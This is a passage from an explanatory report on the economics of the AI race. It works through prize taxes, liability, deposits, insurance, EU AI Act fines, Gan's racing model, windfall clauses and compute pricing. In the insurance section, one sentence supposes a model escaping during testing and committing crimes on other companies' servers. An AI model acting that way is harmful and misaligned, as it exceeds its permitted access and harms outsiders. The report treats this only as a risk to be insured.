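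For example, if *a* is 0.5, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.1, the team buys 4 units and has a 40 percent chance of success. With a 50 percent tax on the prize, it buys 1.5 units and its chance of success falls to 30 percent. With a tax of 80 percent or more, it gives up. Naudé and Dimitri proposed a tax rate that would rise from zero for a fully "friendly" AGI to 100 percent for the most unfriendly one.

They also wanted governments to buy advanced AI systems that fall short of AGI. The contracts could require safety constraints and encourage firms to work together. They wrote that if a coalition of governments led the work, this would amount to nationalising AGI.

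In Naudé and Dimitri's model, government contracts act as a second prize and so increase research. If the contracts were worth 0.4 and the team had at most a 50 percent chance of winning them, it would buy 6 units of research instead of 4, and its chance of reaching AGI would rise from 40 to 43 percent. In their 2018 abstract, they claimed that a second prize would improve the quality of research but also make AGI more likely, which would make public control more urgent. In the abstract of the 2019 journal version, *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, only the claim about making AGI more likely remains.

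In the model, the government assigns the friendliness score, and teams don't choose how much to invest in friendliness. The model therefore shows how a tax could reduce the number of competing teams, but not how it would make the remaining teams more careful. The model also leaves out a problem with timing, because the government would collect the tax only after a team had built its AGI. If the system were dangerous enough to deserve a 100 percent rate, the tax might come too late to prevent harm.

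### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

Firms may not be careful enough even if a disaster would ruin all of them, including the one that caused it. When each firm fears that its rival will launch first, the shared loss can stop affecting its decision.

Suppose the first firm to launch a system takes the whole market, worth *V*, and pays a launch cost of *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, both firms lose *D*, whichever of them launched it. The two firms then expect

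- first to launch: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- other firm: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected disaster loss is the same in both lines, so launching first is better than being second by *πV* − *I*, regardless of *D*. If *π* is 0.8, *I* is 8 and *D* is 100, a firm wants to launch before its rival whenever *V* exceeds 10. But it expects to make money from launching only when *V* exceeds 35, and the two firms together expect to gain only when *V* exceeds 60. At a *V* of 20, the first firm expects to lose 12 and the other 20. Each would rather launch first than be second, although both would be better off if neither launched.

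Liability restores the value of waiting because it falls only on the firm that launches. If that firm must also pay *P* after a disaster, it wants to launch first only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*P*) / *π*.

A liability of 100, equal to *D*, raises the threshold from 10 to 35. A liability of 200 raises it to 60, the point at which launching benefits the two firms together. If the public would also lose *H*, the liability would have to be 2*D* + *H*. A Pigouvian tax based on harm to others would be only *D* + *H*. That is too little here because a firm that expects its rival to launch also ignores its own loss, which it would suffer anyway.

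Sharing the market also weakens the incentive to be first. If the second firm gets 42 percent of *V*, the threshold is again about 60. If the firms split the market equally, each would rather be second and avoid the launch cost.

The cancellation depends on each firm believing that, if it waits, its rival will launch an equally dangerous system. If the rival would also wait, *D* matters a great deal, and the race can become the coordination game described in the second section.

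Fear of disaster can even speed up the race, because a firm that takes the danger seriously and thinks itself the most careful may be the most eager to win. If a firm believes its own system has an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 80 percent, launching first appears to reduce the chance of disaster by five percentage points. That belief adds 5 to the value of launching first when *D* is 100, and 50 when *D* is 1,000.

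### Firms that can't pay

Liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the lab can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. A testing programme that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year but save the lab only $0.5 billion, so the lab would skip it.

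Liability can also come too late. Courts need years to decide large claims, and after the worst disasters there might be no court left, or no one to compensate. Raising the damages wouldn't help then.

A government can reduce both problems by requiring a firm to pay a deposit before launch, which it forfeits if it launches without an independent safety certificate. The firm loses this money whether or not a disaster follows, so the deposit can be smaller than the damages it replaces. In the preemption example, a liability of 200 that has a one-in-five chance of falling due has an expected cost of 40, so the certain loss of a deposit of 40 has the same effect on the decision to launch.

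For a disaster on the scale of a whole economy, even the expected loss could exceed what a firm can deposit. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold for launching. But a firm might forfeit the deposit and launch anyway if it believed that losing the race would put it out of business.

### Pricing the risk through insurance

Insurance can turn a possible future loss into a yearly bill. If the lab in the previous example had to insure the full $1 trillion, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $10 billion a year. The testing programme would cut the premium to $5 billion, so the lab would spend $2 billion on the programme.

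Being insured can also make a firm less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurance can reduce harm only if something already makes firms too careless, such as an inability to pay or pressure from competitors. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it didn't fund the research.

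Firms that can't pay for a disaster have little reason to insure against one, so the law has to require insurance. Trout cites evidence from environmental accidents that firms take less care when bankruptcy limits what they can lose, and that compulsory insurance can reduce this problem. The insurer must also be able to see how careful a firm is and adjust the premium, or the firm will pay the same whether or not it runs safety tests. Insurers can also refuse cover, make it conditional on safety practices, leave the firm to pay part of each loss, or fund safety research themselves.

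Trout expects the largest benefit from insuring rare, severe accidents that harm outsiders. If a faulty product harms the customers who bought it, the maker already stands to lose sales, but customers put much less pressure on the maker when the victims are strangers. This could happen if a model escapes during testing and commits crimes on other companies' servers.

Insurers have often failed in this role. Some have underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information that could be used against them in court. Trout's remedy is to require insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the major developers own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, which would give it a financial reason to report a reckless rival. He would bar a developer from insuring itself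 through a subsidiary, because it would then set its own premium.

The size of the cover limits what any of these arrangements can achieve. If the insurer can pay only $200 billion of the $1 trillion, halving the risk saves the lab $1 billion in premiums and $0.5 billion in expected losses of its own assets. These savings total less than the $2 billion cost of testing, so the lab skips the tests despite being insured. An insurer can go bankrupt too, and has no commercial reason to charge for losses it would never have to pay. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophe claims from which to calculate premiums. Insurance therefore looks most useful for accidents large enough to bankrupt a lab but small enough for an insurer to survive.

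### The European Union's fines

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, for breaking the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The €15 million maximum therefore applies to firms with turnover below €500 million.

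Whether 3 percent is enough depends on how a firm's turnover compares with its gain from cutting corners. In the earlier example of a three-month test and an accident costing the firm $10 billion, skipping the test gained the firm $100 million if its rival was safe and $200 million if its rival was unsafe. A 3 percent fine that was sure to be imposed would exceed both gains if the firm's turnover were above about $6.7 billion. At a turnover of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $150 million, so the firm would run the test only if it was confident enough that its rival would too. In the two-firm example, a firm would need a turnover of 700 for the maximum fine to reach 21. At a turnover of 200, the maximum would be 6, which is less than even the smaller gain of 12.

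These calculations assume that every violation is detected and receives the maximum fine, so they overstate the deterrent. A fine based on turnover is weakest against a lab that has small sales today but hopes to dominate a much larger market. A lab with €1 billion in sales would risk a €30 million fine, however much it stood to gain from winning that market.

The Commission can also inspect models and restrict access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A firm that makes 30 percent of its sales in the EU would lose about 7.5 percent of its annual turnover in a three-month suspension, or two and a half times the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more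 than a one-time penalty.

The European Commission's first step in enforcing the EU AI Act was to send formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, providers can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the Commission can do its own evaluation of a model if the answers are inadequate.

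*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. The Commission appears not to have fined any model provider under its new powers. Civil-society groups had urged it before August to use penalties where appropriate, and an open letter in November again called for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market.

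The absence of fines could mean that the threat is working, since firms that comply aren't fined, or equally that firms are cutting corners and don't expect to pay. The changes firms made after August would be better evidence of whether the threat works, and the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they altered their risk assessments and safety practices after the incidents.

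## Choosing what the payment depends on

A designer can base a payment or penalty on a firm's safety effort, its speed of development, its total resources such as compute, or the prize it earns by winning. These affect different parts of the incentive to race. A subsidy for safety staff, for example, can leave a firm just as eager to finish first.

### What a month of delay costs a lab

Gan splits the incentive to race into parts. He models three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can do the work of a machine learning engineer and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5 percent of its compute into safety, chooses a share for capability research that stays fixed throughout the period, and uses the rest to serve customers. The more compute a lab puts into research, the sooner it reaches the end of the takeoff period.

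Danger comes both from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers, and in Gan's baseline a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the payoffs of all three labs. Otherwise, each lab keeps the value of its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent when all three are level.

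A lab that waits another month loses about 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and 2.5 percent because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. It will wait only if the delay improves its chance of surviving by at least 2.75 percent. But each lab produces only a third of the industry's hazard, so its own delay brings only a third of the improvement that all three labs would get by waiting together. A month of joint delay would therefore have to improve the chance of survival by about 8.25 percent (for example, from 25 percent to 27 percent) before a racing lab would wait voluntarily.

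If a common rule made all three labs wait a month, none would fall behind the others. Each lab would lose 0.25 percent from the delay and gain the whole improvement, so the labs would accept the delay whenever the improvement exceeded 0.25 percent.

Gan calls this minimum improvement a hurdle. With *N* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share *π* of the industry's total value, and a parameter *κ* for how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, a racing lab's hurdle is

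*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The three terms are discounting (0.25 percent), the hazard externality (0.5 percent) and the contest (7.5 percent). The table shows how the labs behave with and without the last two. Applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to his research share gives the 37 months.

| What drives the labs | Hurdle per month | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
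|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The two forces multiply each other, so the share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which force the calculation removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction from removing both. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. For a designer, this means that removing either force alone slows the race a great deal.

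### How far the numbers can be trusted

All these figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed or fitted most of the rest. When he varies his assumptions one at a time, removing the contest first closes 69 to 96 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule.

The assumed level of danger matters most. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the common rule lowers that risk to 3.8 percent, and the racing hurdle is only 1.7 percent a month. Below a risk of about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone make labs put more than half their compute into research, so none of the gap is due to the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. He argues that the risk at full speed should be higher than these general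 estimates, but if it isn't, shrinking the prize would barely slow the labs.

The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month of delay adds more exposure. With a 9-month takeoff and 50 percent research, a month's delay has a benefit of 11 percent from extra safety knowledge and a harm of 6.4 percent from longer exposure, compared with 10.8 and 2.6 percent in the baseline. The benefit is still larger, but a lab whose rivals choose 50 percent would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can, so labs won't all stay at 50 percent, however strong the contest is. If the contest keeps its baseline strength, they put all the compute they can into research.

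The labs in Gan's model are identical. During the race, they can't react to each other and earn no revenue from customers. Letting them react could make restraint easier, as it does for the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan's common rule also leaves out both the public's benefits from better AI and its losses from a catastrophe.

With those cautions, his split gives a way to compare the four things a payment could depend on.

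| Payment depends on | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety effort | The danger at each stage of development | All three reasons to hurry |
| Speed | The gain from finishing a month earlier | The size of the prize |
| Total resources | How much a firm can spend on speed and safety together | The reward for putting resources into speed |
| The winner's prize | The contest | Discounting and the hazard externality |

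### Safety effort

Gan tests what happens if every lab must put more of its compute into safety while remaining free to choose its speed.

| Safety share | Research share | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

(The first section's figure of about 4 percent for the common rule is the one for a 25 percent safety share.)

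More safety work makes racing less deadly but also leads labs to race faster. Once safety research has removed part of the danger, another month of delay removes less, so a lab has less reason to wait. The same happens if safety research becomes more productive. If each month of it yielded 1.5 times as much knowledge and labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 51 percent. But labs would respond by speeding up, raising research from 50 to 78 percent of their compute, so the risk would fall only to 59 percent.

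Two of Gan's assumptions make safety effort look weaker than it may be. He assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns, so raising safety's share of compute fivefold makes learning only 1.6 times as fast. He also assumes labs can take compute from customers without losing revenue. At a 25 percent safety share, his racing labs put the other 75 percent into research and serve no customers. Real labs need the income, so they would probably speed up their research less.

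Gan imposes the safety share instead of letting firms choose it, so the model can't show how large a payment for safety effort would have to be. But it does show why a designer should check whether the required effort takes time. In the two-firm example, a payment of 21 stops the race because a firm has to slow down to count as safe. A firm that can earn the same payment by hiring more testers, without delaying anything, has as much reason to hurry as before. This limits any scheme that audits safety but not speed, including the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026.

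### Speed

A payment or charge based on speed can offset all the extra incentive to race. Gan's common rule does the same by fixing every lab's research share. He doesn't analyse charges, but his formulas imply how large a charge would need to be. At the common rule's pace, a lab that arrived a month earlier would gain 2.75 percent of its expected payoff and lose about 0.08 percent from the added hazard that it takes into account. A charge of about 2.7 percent of that payoff for every month saved would cancel the net gain. For a lab with an expected payoff of $1 trillion, that is $27 billion a month, nearly all of which offsets the incentive created by the contest.

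Nobody can observe how many months a lab has saved, so a regulator would probably charge for the compute used in capability research. A flat price per chip would work badly. In Gan's model, raising research from 50 to 51 percent of compute brings arrival forward by only 0.11 months, but raising it from 0.06 to 0.07 percent brings it forward by more than a month. The second step matters more because it increases the lab's research by about 17 percent, compared with 2 percent for the first. A cap would work better, but an auditor would have to notice when a lab diverted one ten-thousandth of its compute.

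The 69-month rule would nearly halt capability research, and few governments would adopt it. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best common research share is 7.7 percent and the risk is 47 percent. Even this limited rule reduces risk more than a 25 percent safety share does without a rule.

Slowing down helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. When Gan sets the yield of safety research to zero, delay leaves the labs exposed to dangerous models for longer, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. A designer who restricts speed therefore has reason to fund safety research as well.

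A payment that slows only one lab reduces risk much less than one that slows all three. Suppose a foundation persuades one lab to adopt the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent. Its two rivals still produce two-thirds of the original hazard, so the risk would fall only to about 61 percent if they didn't change their behavior. In Gan's simulation, they cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, which lowers the risk to 57 percent. The total reduction in risk is 27 percent of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds all three labs.

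In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business. If it is worth less, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what a single firm can do. They argue in their account for the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Both models require that the firm can bind itself to going slower. Otherwise, a lab in Gan's model would speed up again, because it gains by racing whenever the others hold back.

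### Publishing capability findings

A designer could also pay labs to publish what they learn about building stronger models. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all would advance together and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would move every lab forward and raise the hazard for all in the same proportion, so the lab would weigh the full hazard against the full gain. In Gan's model, this complete openness slows labs to the same pace as the common rule.

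The result depends on labs publishing everything immediately. A lab that published six months late would keep a six-month head start, which multiplies its odds against a rival by almost 1.6. If labs kept some research private, some of the race would return, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published. Publication would also make the firms' technologies more alike, which Choi and colleagues found makes premature release more likely. Paying labs to publish safety research avoids this problem but doesn't remove the contest.

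### Total resources and the number of firms

Governments can tax compute, restrict it or subsidise it without asking what firms use it for. Such a policy changes how much a firm can do, but the firm still decides how to divide its resources between speed and safety. (A discount only on compute for safety work is a payment for safety effort, and raises questions about prices and firm size that the next section covers.)

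In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When few firms are competing, the extra resources can also lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once it arrives, because firms spend some of them on safety. Past a critical number of firms, extra resources raise that chance.

The effect reverses once reaching AGI is no longer worthwhile for the firms on average, although they keep racing. This is probably because each firm's speed affects when AGI arrives. When firms expect AGI to benefit them, part of the reward for speed is getting it sooner. That reward shrinks when everyone is already moving quickly, so extra resources can go to safety. When firms expect AGI to harm them on average, each holds back a little to postpone it. But if better-funded rivals will build it soon anyway, one firm's restraint postpones it very little,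 so that firm may as well try to win.

A compute tax could therefore make AI more dangerous if only two or three firms are competing, because it could lead them to cut safety teams along with training runs. In a crowded industry, the same tax could make AI safer, because cheap compute could intensify the race. Dziuda, an economist who helped develop the model, suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. But a subsidy introduced before the limit is in place could attract enough new firms to push the industry past the critical number.

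Nobody knows that number for the real AI industry. It depends on how much firms expect to gain from AGI and to lose in a catastrophe. One clue would be whether firms think they would be better off if nobody built AGI. Without that information, a tax on total compute is risky, whereas a rule on how firms divide their compute acts directly on the choice that matters.

More firms also mean more danger in Gan's model, but for a different reason. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool of resources among however many firms there are, whereas each lab added in Gan's model brings its own compute.

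| Number of labs | Hurdle per month | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With each additional lab, every lab takes a smaller fraction of the hazard into account and has one more rival to take the prize from. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab brings its own hazard instead, labs may slow down as their number grows beyond three, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value. Total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five in every case Gan calculates.

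A new competitor can also make the race safer if it has different aims. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public AI project that puts safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful. A government could then fund such a project instead of paying existing firms, but the project would help only if it stayed cautious when it fell behind.

### Sharing the prize

A designer can weaken the contest by making the winner share what it earns. Suppose the winner of a two-firm race earns 100 and the loser nothing. Each firm has an even chance if both are safe or both cut corners, but a firm that cuts corners alone wins 80 percent of the time. Cutting corners therefore raises a firm's chance of winning by 30 percentage points whatever its rival does, which is worth 30. If it also adds 6 more to the firm's expected accident losses than it saves in safety spending, the net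 gain from cutting corners is 24.

If the winner must give the loser a fraction *σ* of the prize, the firms compete only for the difference between 100(1 − *σ*) and 100*σ*. The gain from cutting corners becomes

30(1 − 2*σ*) − 6,

which reaches zero when *σ* is 40 percent. If the winner gives the money to outsiders instead, the gain is 30(1 − *σ*) − 6, and it has to give away 80 percent. Sharing with the rival works twice as well because it makes losing more attractive as well as making winning less so.

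The example also shows when sharing the prize is not enough. If the firm's own accident losses equal what it saves by skipping safety, the winner has to give up half the prize to make the firm indifferent between skipping safety and investing in it. If the savings exceed those losses, even an equal split leaves the firm a reason to skip safety. The designer then also has to pay for safety or charge firms for cutting corners.

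Profit sharing doesn't require anyone to audit safety, because the transfer depends only on profits. In the two-firm example from the first section, a firm that cuts corners alone earns 52 and its safe rival earns 5. If the firm with higher profits had to hand over 43 percent of the difference, these payoffs would become about 32 and 25.2. Safety would then be the dominant strategy. Against a safe rival, a firm would earn 40 by being safe and 32 by cutting corners, and against an unsafe rival, it would earn 25.2 by being safe and 25 by cutting corners. But firms could hide profits, and an honest firm that earned more because its product was better would also have to pay.

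In Gan's model, dividing half of the prize equally among the three labs would lower research from 50 to 8.4 percent of compute and the risk from 75 to 48.7 percent. Dividing all of it would lower the risk to 12 percent. The labs would still move somewhat too fast because each would ignore two-thirds of the hazard it creates. They would also still discount the future, and may do so more steeply as the danger grows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which higher existential risk makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing it. If the labs' discount rate rose from 3 to 12 percent a year, the racing hurdle in Gan's formula would rise from 8.25 to 10.5 percent a month.

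Choi and colleagues divide the problem in a similar way. Reducing the first mover's advantage brings each firm's decision closer to what would maximise the firms' joint profit, and liability brings that joint profit closer to the public interest. In the earlier release example, cutting the first mover's market share from 80 to 60 percent was enough to make both firms wait. Choi and colleagues warn that governments have few ways to change that share directly, and think rules on release may be necessary instead.

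### Windfall clauses

The best-known proposal for sharing the prize is the windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI firm to donate a large part of its profits if they become extraordinarily high. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest a threshold of around 1 percent of the world's economic output, or roughly $1 trillion a year today. Their main aim was to spread the wealth from AI, not to slow a race. They argue that a firm gives up little by signing now, because such profits are unlikely, and that it may gain goodwill from employees, customers and governments.

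Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, examine the effect on safety by adding the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. In that model, *e* measures how much a team minds a rival winning, where 0 means not at all and 1 means as much as a disaster. Bova and his co-authors let the winner donate a fraction *τ* of the prize, and use *d* to measure on the same scale how much the teams mind the money going to the chosen causes. The teams then behave as if *e* had fallen to

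*e*(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*).

If everyone knows who is ahead, and the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of *s*, the smallest pledge that produces complete safety is

*τ* = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *sd*).

For example, suppose *s* is 0.5, so the leader's AI has an even chance of causing a disaster, and *d* is 0.3. The leader then has to pledge 59 percent of the prize. Its expected payoff still rises, from 0.5 to 0.82, because it no longer risks losing everything in a disaster. The leader gains from such a pledge whenever *d* is at most 1/(1 + *s*), or 0.67 in this case.

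If the firms sign before anyone knows who is ahead, only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees complete safety. With two teams, *μ* at 2 and *e* at 0.5, the firms would still accept this pledge if *d* were no higher than about 0.4. The limit on *d* rises as the race becomes more dangerous, because firms then have more to gain from ending it.

This is more optimistic than Gan's result, in which a 12 percent risk remains even when the whole prize is shared. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and the winner loses everything if it does, so a team that no longer cares who wins has no reason to accept any risk. In Gan's model, labs create danger throughout the race, whether or not they win, and most of it falls on others.

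The clause also works only if every serious competitor signs. A firm that signed alone would find it harder to raise money, because investors could earn more from a rival that kept all its profits. Bova and colleagues therefore have the clause take effect only if everyone signs, like the contracts in Segal's analysis. They find that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who is ahead. But a firm that had already won might be powerful enough to ignore it, and no payment scheme can do much to prevent that.

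Who controls the donations also matters. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects to a version that would in effect transfer the money from a company's investors to its chief executive. Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers value the donations equally. If the winning executive valued control of the money as much as profit, while rivals minded it at 0.6 on the scale above, donating the whole prize would widen the gap between winning and losing from 0.5 to 0.6. An independent fund, or one that the losing firms helped to run, would avoid this.

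A public stake in AI companies can spread wealth without affecting the race. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive proposed giving about 5 percent of the company to a public fund, with other American developers doing the same, according to a Financial Times report relayed in a newsletter by Morin (2026). Such a fund would take on 5 percent of the prize and of every other outcome, including the losses from a catastrophe. The private owners' payoffs would all shrink by the same proportion, so in Gan's model the labs would race exactly as fast. To slow them, a fund would have to take a larger percentage from the winner than from the losers.

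### The cost to innovation

Anything that shrinks the prize also reduces the incentive to develop useful AI, including safe projects. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a 50 percent tax on the prize cut a lone team's research from 4 units to 1.5, and a promise to donate half would have the same effect. A lab using AI to design medicines might give up a valuable but commercially risky project if it could keep only half the profit.

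How serious this is depends on whether firms are already moving too fast. In Gan's racing scenario, the policy is meant to slow research, but in a race with little danger, slower research only delays useful products. A charge based on danger or speed can exempt low-risk work, while a rule based only on profits applies equally to a cure for a disease and a recklessly built AGI.

A high threshold protects ordinary innovation, since a firm expecting to earn $20 billion a year would never reach $1 trillion. But the windfall clause then won't stop such a firm from cutting its testing time to win next year's customers. Lowering the threshold enough to change this would tax many successful products that pose no unusual danger.

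## Setting rates for firms of different size and cost

The firms in the two-firm example are identical, so the same rate can work for both. Many models of AI safety, including Tsoy's, make the same simplification. Real developers range from start-ups to some of the world's largest companies, and a large firm might happily pay a fine that would bankrupt a start-up. Safety also costs some firms more than others, and firms know their own costs far better than a regulator does.

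### A large firm and a small one

Suppose firm A has revenue of 80 and firm B has revenue of 20. Being safe costs each firm a fixed 6, for things like a testing team and legal advice, plus 5 percent of its revenue. If only one firm cuts corners, it takes 10 of revenue from its rival. Harm falls only on outsiders, so it doesn't affect either firm's profit. Leaving aside other costs, the firms earn:

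| | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 70 | 13 |
| Only A unsafe | 90 | 3.5 |
| Only B unsafe | 60.5 | 30 |
| Both unsafe | 80 | 20 |

If B is safe, A gains 20 by cutting corners, because it saves 10 in safety costs and takes 10 in revenue from B. If A is safe, B gains only 17, because it saves 7 in safety costs and takes the same 10 in revenue. If the rival is unsafe, A gains 19.5 and B gains 16.5. Each gain is 0.5 smaller because a safe firm that has lost 10 in revenue spends 0.5 less on safety, so it saves less by cutting corners.

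Each firm earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other firm does. In this case, each also earns more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so only the harm to outsiders justifies intervening.

B has less to gain from cutting corners than A, but its gain is much larger relative to its size. Safety costs 12.5 percent of A's revenue and 35 percent of B's, mostly because B spreads the fixed cost over fewer sales. The 10 in revenue that shifts between the firms is an eighth of A's sales and half of B's.

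### Flat, proportional and mixed fines

A flat fine must exceed 20 to make safety dominant for both firms. A fine based on turnover must exceed about 24 percent for A and 82.5 percent for B. For both firms, the required rate is highest when the rival is also unsafe, because the firm then has less revenue to fine. B's threshold is 82.5 percent because in that case it gains 16.5 by being unsafe and has revenue of 20.

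| Fine for cutting corners | A | B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unsafe | Unsafe | 80 | 20 |
| 18 | Unsafe | Safe | 72 | 3.5 |
| 21 | Safe | Safe | 70 | 13 |
| 25% of revenue | Safe | Unsafe | 60.5 | 22.5 |
| 83% of revenue | Safe | Safe | 70 | 13 |
| 16 plus 5% of revenue | Safe | Safe | 70 | 13 |

A flat fine that is slightly too low hurts the small firm, B. With a fine of 18, B becomes safe while A pays the fine, keeps cutting corners and takes half of B's customers. A proportional fine that is too low helps B instead. At 25 percent, A becomes safe while B cuts corners and, after paying a fine of 7.5, still earns more than it did with no fine.

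Raising the proportional rate to 83 percent would make both firms safe, but if an auditor wrongly found A unsafe, A would be fined about 66, nearly all of its profit.

The mixed fine in the last row avoids both problems because it has the same structure as the firms' gains. In every case, a firm's gain from cutting corners is 15.5 plus 5 percent of the revenue it earns when unsafe, so this fine exceeds the gain by 0.5. A regulator could also charge the higher of a fixed sum and a share of revenue, as the EU does, as long as the fixed sum is large enough to deter small firms. In the example, the higher of 17.5 and 25 percent of revenue would work.

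None of these formulas protects B from an auditor's mistake. If an auditor wrongly found B unsafe, even the mixed fine would take 17, more than B's profit of 13. The same mistake would cost A 20 of its profit of 70. Any fine large enough to deter a firm whose gain is 85 percent of its revenue could also bankrupt that firm if the auditor is wrong, so auditing errors matter most for small firms.

A subsidy avoids that danger. With the same figures, paying each firm slightly more than 20 for being safe would cost the government just over 40. Paying A slightly more than 20 and B slightly more than 17 would cost just over 37, but A, the larger firm, would then receive more than B.

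### The price of compute

A government or cloud supplier can also influence firms through the price of compute, and can charge some firms less than others. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model how firms respond. Each firm buys compute at a price *r* per unit and divides it between improving its system's performance (*X*ₚ) and making the system safe (*X*ₛ). Performance *p* and safety *s* are then

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚᵝ

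*s* = *A* × *X*ₛᵅ / *p*ᶿ

*B* and *A* measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work, and *β* and *α* measure how quickly the output of each kind grows with compute. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves *s* unless the firm puts more compute into safety.

A firm's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, so a firm with twice its rival's performance wins two-thirds of the time. Its chance of not causing a disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*), which is 90 percent when *s* is 9. The winner receives 1 if there is no disaster. In a disaster, nobody wins and each firm loses *d*. Any firm can cause a disaster in the main version of the model, but only the winner can in an alternative version.

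The first claim concerns a single price for identical firms. Halving the price lets a firm double both uses of compute for the same money, which multiplies *s* by 2 to the power of *α* − *θβ*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 2, *s* falls by 29 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If *θ* is 0.5, *s* rises by 19 percent. A higher price therefore makes AI safer exactly when

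*θ* > *α*/*β*,

or, loosely, when performance scales faster than safety.

Firms also adjust how much they spend, which dampens the effect. Suppose there are two identical firms, *d* is 1, and *A* is set so that the chance of disaster is 9.8 percent. Solving the model's equations shows that halving the price of compute changes this chance only slightly, raising it to 10.8 percent if *θ* is 2 and lowering it to 8.8 percent if *θ* is 0.5.

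Nobody has measured *θ* for advanced AI, so a designer can't be sure whether a compute tax would raise or lower safety. Jensen and his co-authors cite research in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. That is weak evidence about whether a much more powerful system would be harder to control.

### Which firm to subsidise

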